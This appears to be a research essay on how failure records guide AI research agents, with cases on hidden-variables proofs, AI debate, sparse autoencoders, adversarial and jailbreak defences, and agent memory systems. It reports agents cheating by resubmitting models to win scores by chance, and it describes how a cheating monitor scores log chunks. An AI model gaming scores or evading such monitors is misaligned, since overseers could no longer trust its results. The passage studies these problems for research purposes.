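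Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by deleting reports of failed directions from the survey and the forum, then checking whether agents tried those directions more often. If the agents did not, a better failure record would do little to widen their search. The test would need several runs with the reports and several without, because Chen and colleagues' scores varied so much by chance.

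### Finding retries in the logs

Some of the evidence may already exist in the logs of completed runs, but a text search will not find it reliably because agents often give familiar ideas new names. In Chen and colleagues' study, the best human proposal against deception was presented as consistency training, while the agents' best method was titled "Truth-Conditional Continuation Routing". The central mechanism of both is training the model to give the same honest answer with or without pressure.

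The wording also gets worse as a run goes on, and one alignment team has found that its agents' descriptions of their work always drift into language that outsiders can barely follow. The team runs groups of four to six Claude agents for about 16 hours at a time, which produces a couple of hundred submissions. The researcher in charge of one run had dismissed it entirely before a closer look revealed periods of useful work.

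Agents sometimes repeat an experiment for reasons other than retrying a failure. Chen and colleagues found agents cheating in 39 of their 1,601 logs, and in 26 of these the agent had resubmitted the same model in the hope of getting a better score by chance. One agent described this as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Counting such repeats as retries would overestimate how willing agents are to return to a failed approach.

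Automated log readers may also miss over-deference to recorded failures. Chen and colleagues' monitor splits each long log into pieces, scores each piece for signs of cheating, and keeps the highest score. This works when a single step reveals the cheating, but over-deference may be visible only to a reader who connects a failure noted on the first day with an experiment missing from the second day's plan.

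Researchers could instead pause a run, copy the agent's conversation, and ask the agent in the copy which approaches it has ruled out and why. The team with the 16-hour runs already uses such check-ins to ask agents about their goals. Researchers would still need to check the answers against the agent's later experiments, because the models that Wang, Griffin and colleagues trained on false claims sometimes acted on a claim they rejected when asked.

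## Cases in which a recorded dead end was reopened or stayed closed

Automated researchers have so far worked for days or weeks at a time, too short for most of their records to go out of date, so this section draws on the longer history of human research. The cases are a proof in physics, an alignment protocol, an experimental result and a long run of failed defences. They show how a dead end can stay closed for years and what it takes to reopen one.

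### A proof against hidden variables

Quantum mechanics usually predicts only the probability of each measurement result. Some physicists have hoped that these probabilities reflect our ignorance of further facts about each particle, called hidden variables, that determine the result in advance. In 1932 the mathematician John von Neumann published an argument against this idea. As later physicists commonly told the history, his argument was accepted as proof that hidden variables were impossible, and the question stayed closed until the physicist John Bell showed in 1966 that the proof was flawed.

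Von Neumann started from four assumptions. The disputed one is about averages over many particles:

average of (R + S) = average of R + average of S

In quantum mechanics, the average of R + S equals the average of R plus the average of S for any two physical quantities R and S, even if nobody can measure both on the same particle at once. Von Neumann's argument also applied this rule to any smaller group of particles that share the same hidden variables. Every particle in such a group gives the same result, so the average is that result, and the rule then requires individual results to add up.

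The results of spin measurements along different axes do not simply add. In suitable units, a particle's spin along each of two perpendicular axes is always +1 or −1, so adding the two would give 2, 0 or −2. But physicists measure the combined quantity in a separate experiment, along the diagonal, and always get +1.41 or −1.41 (the square root of 2).

The contradiction disappears if the rule has to hold only for the collection of particles as a whole. Bell built a simple model of this kind for a single spin. The table shows a version for particles prepared with a spin of +1 along the first axis.

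| Share of particles | Spin along first axis | Spin along second axis | Sum of the two | Combined quantity when measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | +1 | +1 | 2 | +1.41 |
| 35% | +1 | −1 | 0 | +1.41 |
| 15% | +1 | −1 | 0 | −1.41 |
| Average | +1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The sum differs from the measured value for every particle, but the two averages agree. Hidden variables like these would reproduce the averages that quantum mechanics predicts.

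Grete Hermann, a German philosopher and physicist, published the objection in 1935. *Homer nodded* (Mermin and Schack, 2018) quotes her remark that von Neumann's proof "stands or falls with this assumption". Few physicists noticed her criticism, and it became part of the usual history only after *Hidden Variables and the Two Theorems of John Bell* (Mermin, 1993) drew attention to it.

*Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof* (Dieks, 2018) gives ordinary reasons for the neglect. Hermann's essay appeared within three years of the proof, but in a little-known philosophy series where few physicists would find it, and her four-page summary for a leading science journal did not mention von Neumann. She also concluded that physicists had no need to look for hidden variables. Niels Bohr and Werner Heisenberg had read an earlier draft and took it seriously, and their colleague Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker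 conceded in a letter that the mathematics alone could not rule out hidden variables.

A working counterexample did more to reopen the question. In 1952 David Bohm published a hidden-variable theory that made the same predictions as quantum mechanics, and Bell later said that in it he had seen the impossible done. Louis de Broglie, who had proposed a similar theory in the 1920s, returned to it and admitted that he had thought von Neumann's theorem more general than it was. The theorem cannot be why he first gave up, because he had met strong objections at a conference in 1927, five years before von Neumann's book, but it may have kept him from trying again.

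Bohm's theory made no new predictions that experimenters could test. The main benefit was that it led Bell to ask whether every hidden-variable theory must let distant events influence each other. He proved that any such theory must if it is to match quantum mechanics, and his result is now far better known than von Neumann's.

### Was the proof wrong or misread?

The philosophers of physics Bub (2010), in *Von Neumann's 'No Hidden Variables' Proof*, and Dieks think that Bell attacked something von Neumann never claimed. They treat the rule about averages as a definition of what "R + S" means when nobody can measure R and S together, and a definition cannot be false. On this reading, the real assumption is that every physical quantity corresponds to a mathematical object called an operator, as in ordinary quantum mechanics. Von Neumann proved that a hidden-variable theory has to break that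 correspondence.

Bohm's theory does break it. In his theory, a particle in a closed box can be at rest, yet measuring its momentum gives a nonzero value because the measurement sets the particle moving. Dieks points out that Bohm and de Broglie understood in the early 1950s that von Neumann had excluded only theories of a particular kind. Von Neumann had written that it would be an exaggeration to say that causality was finished.

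Mermin and Schack disagree, arguing that von Neumann's other assumptions already define the sum, so the rule about averages is a substantive claim that can fail by itself. They think he overlooked this assumption and blamed the wrong ones for the contradiction. *Hidden Variables* (2024) defends von Neumann and suggests that readers mistook his argument for an impossibility proof, possibly because of a mistranslated German word.

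Whoever is right, "hidden variables are impossible" is a stronger conclusion than von Neumann's argument supports. He labelled his assumptions in his book, so more care there would have helped only a little. Other people left the assumptions out when they repeated the conclusion. Even careful corrections can be distorted when others repeat them. *Provability of Consistency* (2026), a preprint on mathematical logic, quotes Dieks's summary of the standard story as if it were his own account, although he wrote it to reject that story.

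An agent could drop each assumption in turn and check how much of quantum mechanics still holds, but only if it has the full list of assumptions and not just the conclusion. This test would expose the gap if Mermin and Schack are right, or show what a hidden-variable theory has to look like if Bub and Dieks are right.

It is harder to say how much research the theorem prevented. Dieks finds little detailed discussion of hidden variables among leading physicists before 1952, and some writers of the time understood that the theorem had limits. Physicists may have ignored hidden variables mainly because quantum mechanics worked so well without them.

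### Debate and the flaw nobody can find

AI debate is a closer match to conceptual alignment research. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems on questions too hard for people. Two systems argue about an answer in front of a human judge. One breaks its answer into smaller claims, the other picks a claim to challenge, and they repeat this until a claim is simple enough for the judge to check. The researchers hoped that an honest debater could always lead the judge to the false claim in a dishonest argument.

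Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* reported in 2020 that trials with human debaters had not borne out the hope that a dishonest debater could be caught by finding the false claim in a supporting argument. The number 8,633, which is 89 × 97, shows how this was supposed to work. A dishonest debater says that 8,633 is prime because it has no factor from 2 to 50 and none from 51 to 92. Together these claims would prove it, since a number that is not prime always has a factor greater than 1 and no larger than its square root, which here is just under 93. But the second claim is false, and anyone with a calculator can find that out.

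Quick tests can show whether a number of about 600 digits is prime, but they don't reveal its factors, and there is no known practical way to find them. Both debaters then know that one of the two claims is false, but neither knows which. The honest debater has to guess, and if it guesses wrong, it ends up attacking a true claim.

Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem. They thought a judge could learn to spot the trick with prime numbers, but they found the same problem in physics questions about icebergs and balls on strings. Honest arguments about such questions can also have many steps, and an honest debater can't prove every step beyond doubt. Honest and dishonest arguments therefore look much the same to a judge, who sees one debater call a long argument sound and the other say it contains a mistake somewhere. If one step in 1,000 is wrong, checking one step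 at random finds the mistake 0.1% of the time.

They left a good record. They wrote that they had no fix and that the problem might be an important limit on debate, but that a judge could still trust an argument short enough to search or robust enough to stay correct unless it contained many mistakes. They doubted that this would cover many of the important decisions.

### A debater that can be unsure

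Four years later, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras found a partial solution. They stopped breaking arguments into parts, which removed the problem but required the debaters to write out every argument in full. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) went back to breaking arguments into parts and gave the opponent an easier task.

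One debater, the prover, still splits its answer into claims. The other, the estimator, no longer has to find the false claim and only gives a probability that each claim is true. The prover then chooses a claim and bets that the estimator's probability is too high or too low, winning or losing points according to how far that probability was from the truth.

Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten claims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. The estimator gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks a claim and bets that 90% is too low, it wins 0.1 points nine times in ten and loses 0.9 points once. It gains nothing on average, so it no longer benefits from hiding a flaw from everyone, including itself.

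An estimator could abuse this freedom by being vague. If an honest argument has 100 steps, all of which have to be true, the estimator can rate each step at 99% and still claim that the conclusion is false because some step must be wrong. The prover can't punish this effectively, since each rating is off by only one percentage point.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore add an assumption that they call stability. If each claim has at most some small chance of being wrong, then

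chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × chance that a single claim is wrong

This must hold however the errors are combined, and ρ (rho) must be small. For the argument with 100 necessary steps, ρ is 100, so a 1% chance of error at each step could overturn the conclusion every time. The paper's example of a stable argument is about whether most studies support a drug. If 200 out of 300 do, about 50 of those must be wrong before the majority disappears, so ρ is 4. A 1% chance of error in each study could then overturn the conclusion at most 4% of the time.

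An honest prover can win if it knows a stable way to break its answer into claims and can judge each claim correctly. When no stable argument is available, the protocol rejects the answer even if it is true. A dishonest prover gains no advantage from instability, so the stability assumption makes the protocol less useful but not less safe.

The new protocol, prover-estimator debate, works for arguments that can survive a few mistakes, a case Barnes and Christiano had left open. It also uses that robustness more efficiently than challenging claims at random, which would take about 100,000 debates to catch one hidden flaw with ten claims per round and five rounds. If ρ is 4, prover-estimator debate needs on the order of 1,000 debates to produce a useful training signal.

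A better record would probably not have brought this about sooner, because it depended on an idea that no one had yet had. Irving, who had helped propose debate, was one of the people who found that idea. Researchers often go back to a method because it is theirs. An agent that starts each session afresh doesn't have that reason to go back unless its harness assigns it the method.

Nobody knows how many important questions have stable arguments. Mathematical proofs often depend on every step, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest handing the mathematical parts to software that checks proofs. It is also unclear whether a better protocol could work without stability. Their guarantee covers average performance over many questions, so a judge can still be wrong about any particular one. Human judges may make systematic errors, and debaters may hide information in the claims they choose.

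Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a good estimator exists, but their construction requires access to the true answers, so developers would have to obtain one through ordinary training. Their upper bound on the estimator's size also grows more than eightfold with each extra claim per round. Experiments with language models are still needed to show whether the approach works.

The positive result also needed correcting, because the main theorem in an earlier preprint relied on a definition of stability that used the wrong kind of probability. Three researchers who later joined the project found and fixed the error, and the corrected theorem is in the July 2026 revision. The revised abstract claims only to "mitigate" the problem. A note that the obfuscated arguments problem is solved would therefore mislead an agent as much as a note that debate failed.

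### Sparse autoencoders

A language model represents a piece of text internally as a list of thousands of numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that approximates this list by adding a few entries from a large dictionary, which it learns from examples. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues describe the method in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* as a way to find interpretable features without telling the network what to look for. An entry might respond to legal language or to requests for help with a crime. In an early progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team named scaling the method to larger models as one of its two main goals.

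In March 2025 the team made research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) a lower priority. *Negative results for SAEs on downstream tasks and deprioritising SAE research* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of whether SAE dictionaries help to detect harmful intent in users' requests. The team compared them with linear probes, simple detectors that take a weighted sum of the model's raw internal numbers. The hardest test gave the detectors kinds of jailbreak that were not in their training data. The team expected a detector built on a few readable dictionary entries to do well on this test, because it would be less likely to have learned accidental patterns.

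The linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A detector that used a single dictionary entry could not fit its own training examples. With about 20 entries, it fitted them and handled similar requests well, but it did clearly worse on the new jailbreaks. Training the autoencoders on conversations closed about half of the gap. Because of these results and parallel work, Smith and colleagues lowered the priority of this research, as the update's title announces, but only "for the moment".

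A month earlier, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, had found much the same on a wider range of detection tasks. Sparse autoencoders did best on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods did not consistently improve results. The agreement is reassuring, although two researchers belonged to both groups, so the groups were not fully independent.

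In this case, the records of positive results held up worst. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* lists positive results, such as removing bias from a classifier, but each came from a detailed study of a single example, and some of these studies compared the method with weak alternatives. Two of the researchers write in *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* that promising results kept disappearing when they looked harder for a strong competing method, and that their final results were "substantially more negative" than the ones they had posted a few months before.

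Later work has not overturned the finding. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites it alongside a more basic problem: nobody knows a model's true features, so it is hard to tell whether a dictionary has found them. But Peng, Movva and colleagues argued in a 2025 position paper, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*, that the negative results come from one type of task, in which researchers already know which concept they want to detect and have labelled examples of it. A linear probe can learn directly from those labels, which leaves little for a dictionary to add. There are no labels for a problem that nobody has thought of, so researchers can't train a probe to find it.

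The dead end has therefore stayed closed for using sparse autoencoders to detect known concepts, and probably should, but their use for discovery is still an open question. Kantamneni and colleagues likewise wrote that they could not discount other uses. Recording the failure as "worse than linear probes at detecting a known concept from labelled examples" would not take much more space than "sparse autoencoders do not work", and an agent that read the longer version could still try the method when searching a model for unexpected behaviour.

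### Defences that kept failing

Researchers working on adversarial examples deferred too little to recorded failures. An adversarial example is an input, such as a photograph, that has been changed so slightly that people don't notice, but that a model misclassifies. Attackers usually find the changes by following the gradient, a calculation of how each small change to the input affects the model's output. Someone designing a defence can make this calculation useless by adding a step such as random resizing. The standard attack then fails and the defence looks strong, but the adversarial examples still exist, and an attacker can find them with an approximate gradient.

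In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner explained how obfuscated gradients can make a defence look more secure than it is. They found that seven of nine defences from one leading conference depended on this effect, and they defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly. They also listed warning signs and described how to attack such defences properly, so anyone designing a new one had an excellent record of failures to consult.

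Two years later, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated thirteen more published defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). Most of the inventors had tried to test their defence with attacks designed specifically against it, but their attacks were too weak. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found the same pattern in language models in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). They tested twelve defences against jailbreaks and malicious instructions hidden in text. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of these defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates close to zero.

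These failures happen because an attacker can study the defence before choosing an attack. That is true whatever the year and however large or strong the model, so this record has become outdated much more slowly than a typical experimental result.

Still, "defences against adversarial examples fail" would have been a harmful summary. One of the nine defences Athalye and colleagues examined was adversarial training, in which a model trains on attacked images. It kept 47% accuracy under attack on a standard set of small photographs, while several others fell to zero. The record rules out a way of testing defences, but effective defences may still be possible.

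More detail would probably not have prevented the repeats, since the later inventors already knew the advice, but a required step might have. For example, a harness could accept an agent's new defence only after a second agent that fully understands the defence has tried to break it. The same precaution makes sense for monitors that watch AI systems for deception, because the monitored system may also adapt.

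### Why remembered cases mislead

People retell the story of von Neumann's proof against hidden variables because the idea was later revived. They rarely write about an abandoned idea that someone retried without success. A collection of famous comebacks therefore makes retries look more productive than they are. It also leaves out every dead end that would have worked if anyone had returned to it, which has the opposite effect.

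The table compares two invented fields with 1,000 recorded dead ends each. Researchers choose at random which to retry, and their tests are always right.

| | Field A | Field B |
|---|---|---|
| Dead ends that would now work | 20 | 200 |
| Dead ends that researchers retry | 200 | 20 |
| Successful retries | 4 | 4 |
| Fruitless retries | 196 | 16 |
| Working approaches that nobody retries | 16 | 196 |

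Suppose researchers retry 200 recorded dead ends in field A and 20 in field B, and four retries succeed in each field. If a success is worth 20 times the cost of a test, a retry returns on average 40% of its cost in A and four times its cost in B. Researchers should therefore retry less in A and more in B. A historian who collects only success stories would find four in each field and couldn't tell from them which field they came from.

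Hidden variables, debate and sparse autoencoders show that a recorded dead end can be worth reopening and that leaving one closed can be sensible, but not how often either is true. The usual accounts of well-known examples can also be too simple, as Radomski and colleagues found with peptic ulcers and Dieks found with von Neumann's proof about hidden variables.

The work on adversarial example defences comes closest to a proper count. Athalye and colleagues took every defence of a certain type from one conference, so their result of seven out of nine gives some indication of how common the mistake was that year. Tramèr and colleagues picked their thirteen defences to illustrate different lessons, so the failure of all thirteen is much weaker evidence about defences in general.

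Researchers could measure how often recorded dead ends now work by retesting a random sample of failure records under current conditions and publishing every result. If none of 50 retests succeeded, the true share would probably be below 6%, provided that the tests were good enough to detect a success. A four-hour retry with Anthropic's agents costs $88, so all 50 would cost $4,400. This approach is practical only for small experiments, and the result would apply only to the kind of record sampled.

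The histories also concern people, who had personal reasons to return to a dead end. De Broglie had invented the theory he returned to, and Irving had helped to propose the protocol he returned to. Automated researchers lack those motives, but they can search much faster. An agent could find Hermann's objection in minutes, whereas physicists overlooked it for three decades. But the agent would have to look for an objection after reading that von Neumann had settled the matter, and Nakayashiki's agents seldom checked the source of a warning that sounded settled.

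## Recording scope conditions and assumptions

If agents seldom open the source of a warning, the record itself has to state the limits of a failed result. For example, "Self-criticism does not help" could be recorded as "Self-criticism did not help a small model that followed the instruction in 30% of its drafts," which adds the limits in about a dozen words. Several groups have tested more detailed records on agents, mostly with software tasks and simulations. Their results bear on what a record should contain and when an agent should see it.

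### Fields that limit a failure

Wang's bank of negative knowledge is the most explicit attempt to record how far a failure extends. A curator agent reads the code, logs and output of each failed attempt, then writes a description of the failure and chooses values for five fields from fixed lists.

| Field | Allowed values |
|---|---|
| What failed | Implementation, communication or method; in the physics study, also hypothesis or measurement |
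| Scope | Local, regime-bound (limited to certain conditions) or general |
| Strength of the result | Contradicted, partial, inconclusive, unstable, artifact-driven or overclaimed |
| Recommended action | Retry, change the method, narrow the claim or abandon the route |
| Risk | Low (omission), medium (drift) or high (false progress) |

The self-criticism note would be much better if its author had been required to choose "regime-bound", "inconclusive" and "retry". But "regime-bound" doesn't identify the regime. There is no field for the model's size or its tendency to ignore the instruction, so those details would have to go in the free text. There is also no field for when to revisit the failure. "Regime-bound" implies that the result might differ elsewhere, and "retry" recommends another attempt, but neither specifies what change to wait for.

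An agent that uses the bank has to mark each record as adopted or rejected and give a reason that refers to the recorded failure. A supervisor can then see why the agent obeyed a warning or ignored it. Every agent with a bank had to follow this rule, so Wang's results do not show how much the rule itself contributes.

In one of the physics simulations, an agent used the rule as intended. It had to simulate solitary waves meeting a moving step in a current, and to choose how strongly to smooth the calculation to keep false ripples from spoiling it. One record gave a safe range for waves with smooth starting shapes. According to another, this range was about 13 orders of magnitude too weak for a step. The agent rejected the range and gave that as its reason. However, it did not have to work out the limit itself, because the limit was already recorded.

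The same warning included a smoothing value that worked, and the agent noted that the value came from exactly the same starting shape as its own problem. The increase from zero to three of the three problems solved therefore came partly from looking up an answer. Agents with only success records also solved this problem, but only agents with failure records solved the other two.

Wang also gave the bank to agents working on a related wave system. On one task, an agent chose a family of methods that had worked for the original equations. The new system used a different sign convention, which made those methods sharpen errors they should have smoothed out. Agents without a bank also failed this task, so the mistake did not turn a success into a failure. On another task, agents with the old records succeeded and agents that also had records from the new system failed, but there were so few runs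 that this could be chance.

The results on 38 programming tasks show what a compact record can and cannot do.

| What the next attempt receives | Tasks solved, out of 38 | Size of the memory, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 | 0 |
| One record of one failure | 14 | 296 |
| Code and errors from earlier attempts, over three rounds | 17 | 1,109 |
| One record of three failures | 18 | 795 |

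Agents with a record of three failures had one more attempt than agents that worked from the raw errors, so the difference of one task means little. The typical task also used more tokens with the longer record, about 101,000 counting every attempt and the curator's work, compared with 56,000 when agents read the raw errors. A good failure record is therefore worth writing mainly when several later agents will use it.

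### Broad lessons and narrow ones

An agent can fail a task by applying a correct lesson to a situation it doesn't cover. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, examined 355 cases in which an agent with a memory failed a task that it had solved in all three attempts without one. A language model compared the runs and traced 184 of these failures to a memory entry that the agent had followed. The entry was wrong in 70 cases, and in 41 it was valid but the agent applied it outside its scope.

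*When Should Agents Remember?* (Tang, Gao et al., 2026) examines how the wording of a lesson affects where it helps and where it does harm. The researchers had agents write a lesson after each task, added it to the agent's memory, and measured its effect on other tasks. Many lessons helped with similar tasks but harmed performance on tasks that only looked similar. Broad lessons did substantially more harm than specific ones. When the researchers rewrote some of the harmful lessons to state explicitly when they applied, they could keep the benefit and reduce the harm. They had already seen where those lessons failed, so choosing the right condition was easier for them than it would be for someone writing a record straight after one experiment.

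One proposed system stores each lesson with a precondition, a change in behaviour, an expected effect and a way to check it. For example, one lesson applies only if the user asks for a round trip and gives the origin, destination and dates. The agent should then select "round trip" and enter both dates before searching, and a program checks the booking database afterwards. Without the precondition, the same lesson might lead an agent to add a return flight to a one-way booking.

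Before storing a lesson, the system runs the agent with and without it on three sets of tasks. It measures success on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Purpose of the tasks | Number of tasks by default | Condition for storing the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Find out whether the lesson helps on new tasks of the intended kind | 8 | Average score rises by at least 3 points |
| Look for situations in which the lesson misfires | 16 | At most 5% of tasks go wrong |
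| Protect tasks the agent can already do | 16 | Average loss is at most 1 point |

If a lesson helps but misfires in some situations, the system tries once to find a narrower precondition that separates the good cases from the bad. It then repeats the tests and rejects the lesson if it still fails.

In one run, the system accepted 104 of 380 candidate lessons. It rejected another 101 that had helped enough on tasks of the intended kind. These 101 misfired in 22.8% of the tasks designed to expose problems, compared with 1.3% for the accepted lessons. An agent that kept every lesson that seemed to help would have stored almost as many risky lessons as sound ones. Without the search for misfires, the share of stored lessons that proved harmful rose from 3.6% to 10.6%.

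Narrowing a lesson's precondition also improved performance. The full system completed 39.8% of tasks on simulated websites, compared with 37.1% without narrowing. The system completed 35.6% with free-form lessons instead of structured ones, and 36.7% when a language model's judgement replaced the three tests. The last result matters for conceptual alignment research, where such a judgement may be all that is available.

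The lessons came from successes as well as failures, and Tang and colleagues do not report results for prohibitions alone. Still, their comparison suggests testing a failure record directly by hiding it from some agents. If agents that have not read "self-criticism does not help" do better on a new model than agents that have, the record is too broad or out of date. The full procedure would cost far more than one retry. Running forty tasks with and without the record takes 80 runs, which would cost $7,040 at $88 for each four-hour run with Anthropic's agents.

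Tang and colleagues' system also monitors each lesson after storing it, and stops using the lesson if the expected effect fails to appear too often or the agent's scores are too low. This would rarely catch an outdated prohibition, because an agent that skips self-criticism can still score acceptably with another method.

### When "failed" means that the code did not run

A research system can build an overly broad claim into its definition of failure. *EvoScientist* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that propose research ideas, write the code to test them, and keep a memory of promising and failed directions. The system records an idea as a failure if the agents cannot produce working code within a fixed number of attempts. If they finish the experiments, a language model decides whether the idea failed, for example because it did worse than an existing method.

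A shortage of working code is weak evidence against an idea. At the stage where the agents implemented the new method, they had up to 12 attempts, and only 21.6% of their code ran, even after they had learned from earlier projects. If each attempt had an independent 21.6% chance of running, all 12 would fail for about 5% of ideas, however good the ideas were. The true share is probably higher, because a method that is hard to code once is likely to be hard every time.

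Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, wrote the code. A stronger model might implement an idea that Haiku could not, so a record of a failed implementation should name the coding model and the number of attempts. A later agent that read "No working code after 12 attempts with Claude 4.5 Haiku" would know that the idea itself is still untested.

The records of failed directions were still useful. Lyu and colleagues removed them and had a language model compare the resulting proposals with the full system's on 30 research questions, two of which concerned alignment. The model judged the proposals written without the records less feasible in 19 comparisons and more feasible in three. It judged them less novel in 13 and more novel in nine, so knowing about past failures did not appear to make the agents' ideas more conventional. This is mildly reassuring about over-deference, but the model rated only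 written proposals, and nobody checked whether the agents had passed over a failed direction that would now succeed.

### When to show a record

Even a well-written failure record can do harm if an agent sees it at the wrong time. *Sentry* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a monitor that checks an agent's last five steps for signs of trouble, such as loops or claims that the agent's observations do not support. When the monitor finds one, it retrieves up to five lessons from similar failures and adds them to the agent's instructions for the next step. It stores a new lesson only if the agent has recovered ten steps later.

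Each lesson contains the type of failure, labels for retrieval, the pattern that signals the problem, and the principle behind the repair. The researchers collected lessons on 50 tasks and then tested the agent on 50 others. The monitor was active in all three versions below.

| Failure lessons the agent could see | Average score in online shopping, from 0 to 1 | Share of steps completed on websites |
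|---|---|---|
| None | 0.251 | 53.3% |
| Up to five, when a matching failure occurred | 0.364 | 65.1% |
| The same, plus the whole list at all times | 0.296 | 59.9% |

Showing the whole list removed 60% of the benefit in shopping and 44% on websites, even though the relevant lessons were still available when the agent needed them. Ji and colleagues saw the same pattern with another memory system, whose shopping score rose from 0.335 to 0.391 when the failure lessons were deleted. In one case, an agent with rules about recovering from bad searches found a suitable product but kept comparing alternatives and never bought it.

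Those comparisons used a model with only 9 billion parameters, and stronger models may cope better with a long list. Lee and colleagues put every lesson into the first message, and their agents still averaged 87.0 across eight sets of tasks, compared with 79.5 without the lessons. The study used a different model, and its lessons came from successes as well as failures and stated when they applied. Any of these differences could explain why the full list helped in one study and hurt in the other.

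Ji and colleagues' method suits under-deference because the harness can show an agent the failure record as soon as it proposes to repeat the experiment. If an agent never considers self-criticism, there is no proposal for a monitor to detect.

The rule of storing only lessons from successful recoveries keeps out advice that never worked, but it also leaves no record of research problems that nobody has yet solved. In 2020, it would have excluded the obfuscated arguments problem in AI debate, for which Barnes and Christiano had no fix.

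### Storing a failure with its assumptions

A failed experiment usually shows that several assumptions cannot all be true, without showing which of them is false. In 1986 the computer scientist Johan de Kleer published assumption-based truth maintenance, a method for handling this in reasoning programs. The program labels each conclusion with the sets of assumptions that imply it. When a set leads to a contradiction, the program stores the whole set and never combines those assumptions again. If it drops one of them, that contradiction no longer prevents it from using the rest together.

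Suppose that the researcher who tested self-criticism had relied on these assumptions:

- A: criticising a draft makes a model agree less with its users' mistakes.
- B: the tested model criticised its drafts when told to.
- C: the test had enough questions to show an improvement.

If all three assumptions were true, the test would have shown an improvement. It didn't, so at least one is false. The three assumptions can be true or false in eight combinations, and the failed test rules out only the one in which all three are true. A is true in three of the other seven.

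Suppose an agent reads the logs, finds that the model followed the instruction in only 30% of drafts, and withdraws B. A and C no longer conflict with anything, so the failed test gives the agent no reason to avoid self-criticism. The bare record, "self-criticism does not help", is written as if the experiment had contradicted A alone. An agent that reads only that record can't withdraw B, because the record doesn't mention it.

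Further failures can strengthen the case against A by ruling out the other explanations. The table shows an invented series of tests on the same model.

| Result | Assumptions that cannot all be true | Ways in which A could still be true |
|---|---|---|
| No improvement in the original test | A, B and C | B is false, C is false, or both |
| No improvement when the harness makes sure that the model criticises every draft | A and C | C is false |
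| No improvement in the same test with enough questions to detect a small effect | A | None |

The three failures in the final row are more informative than a hundred repetitions of the original test would be, because each new test removed a possible reason to dismiss the earlier failures. A reader who sees only the number of failures would miss this.

Assumption B has to name the tested model. If the researcher had written it as "models criticise their drafts when told to", an agent might withdraw it for the old model, then accept it again for a new one that follows instructions well, which would bring back the original contradiction. The new model needs its own version of B, which no test has yet contradicted.

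De Kleer's method treats each assumption as accepted or not, but researchers can also assign probabilities to assumptions. The earlier illustration, in which one failed test lowered an approach's chance of working from 20% to 7%, assumed that the model had carried out the method being tested. If there is a 50% chance that it did, the approach has a 14% chance of working after the failed test. If the logs show that it did not, the chance stays at 20%.

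Wang's format forces a choice even when the logs do not show whether the implementation or the method failed, so later agents may trust a label that was only a guess. A curator could instead list every assumption that might be at fault and mark any that the evidence supports or contradicts.

### A record of the obfuscated arguments problem

The same approach works for conceptual results, which may have no score to report. A bare record of the obfuscated arguments problem might read, "AI debate does not work, because a dishonest debater can hide a flaw in a long argument." The version below covers what Barnes and Christiano reported in 2020. Its confidence ratings are illustrative.

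| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Under the 2020 rules, an honest debater cannot reliably defeat a dishonest argument that contains a false step neither debater can find. |
| Kind of result | Observation from trials, with a worked example. Not a proof that debate cannot work. |
| Conditions tested | Human debaters, on questions that included physics problems. One debater splits its answer into smaller claims and the other chooses one to challenge, until a claim is simple enough for the judge to check. |
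| Assumptions | The judge cannot check the whole argument. Neither debater knows which step is false. One false step can overturn the conclusion. The opponent has to point to the false step to win. |
| Evidence | Debates about icebergs and balls on strings. An argument about a large number whose factors nobody can find in practice. |
| Confidence | High that the problem occurs under these rules. Low that it defeats every form of debate. Unknown how many important questions it affects. |

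This takes about 160 words, probably fewer tokens than one of Wang's records. It would also need a revisit trigger.

An agent checking a proof would look for a false premise. An agent could easily mistake the bare record for a proof, but the "Kind of result" entry makes clear that it can also ask whether other debaters or other questions would give a different result.

The confidence entry has three parts because a single rating would be misleading. A reader who saw only "confidence: high" might apply it to debate in general, when the trials supported it only for one set of rules. Kirgis and colleagues' agent claimed impossibility after six rejected approaches. Under this format, it would have had to defend separate ratings for the small tests and the general conclusion.

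An agent can find research ideas by dropping each assumption in turn. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' later protocol in effect drops the last two. The list shows where a new protocol could differ from the old one, though it would not have supplied the mathematics.

### Assumptions that nobody noticed

One objection is that this record benefits from hindsight. In 2020, the rule that an opponent must find the false step may have looked like part of debate itself rather than an assumption. People are most likely to leave out assumptions they have never thought to question. An incomplete list could make things worse, because an agent that checks every entry and finds none false may conclude that the failure is final.

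The self-criticism example has the same weakness. Suppose all three tests in the table found no improvement because the model could not recognise its own mistakes, so the criticisms the harness made it write for every draft were useless. The researcher never listed the ability to find errors as an assumption, and so rejected self-criticism outright in the final row. The method might help a model that can find its errors, but someone reading the list would see no reason to try it.

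Recording the raw test conditions offers some protection, because a researcher can do it without knowing which conditions matter. If the researcher saved the drafts and the criticisms, a later agent could read a sample, notice that the criticisms rarely named a real error, and add the missing assumption. If the researcher saved only the final scores, the agent would have to rerun the experiment to find this out. A researcher testing debate could likewise keep the transcripts and the exact rules. Someone who doubted that the opponent must point to the false step could then at least see that the trials had required it.

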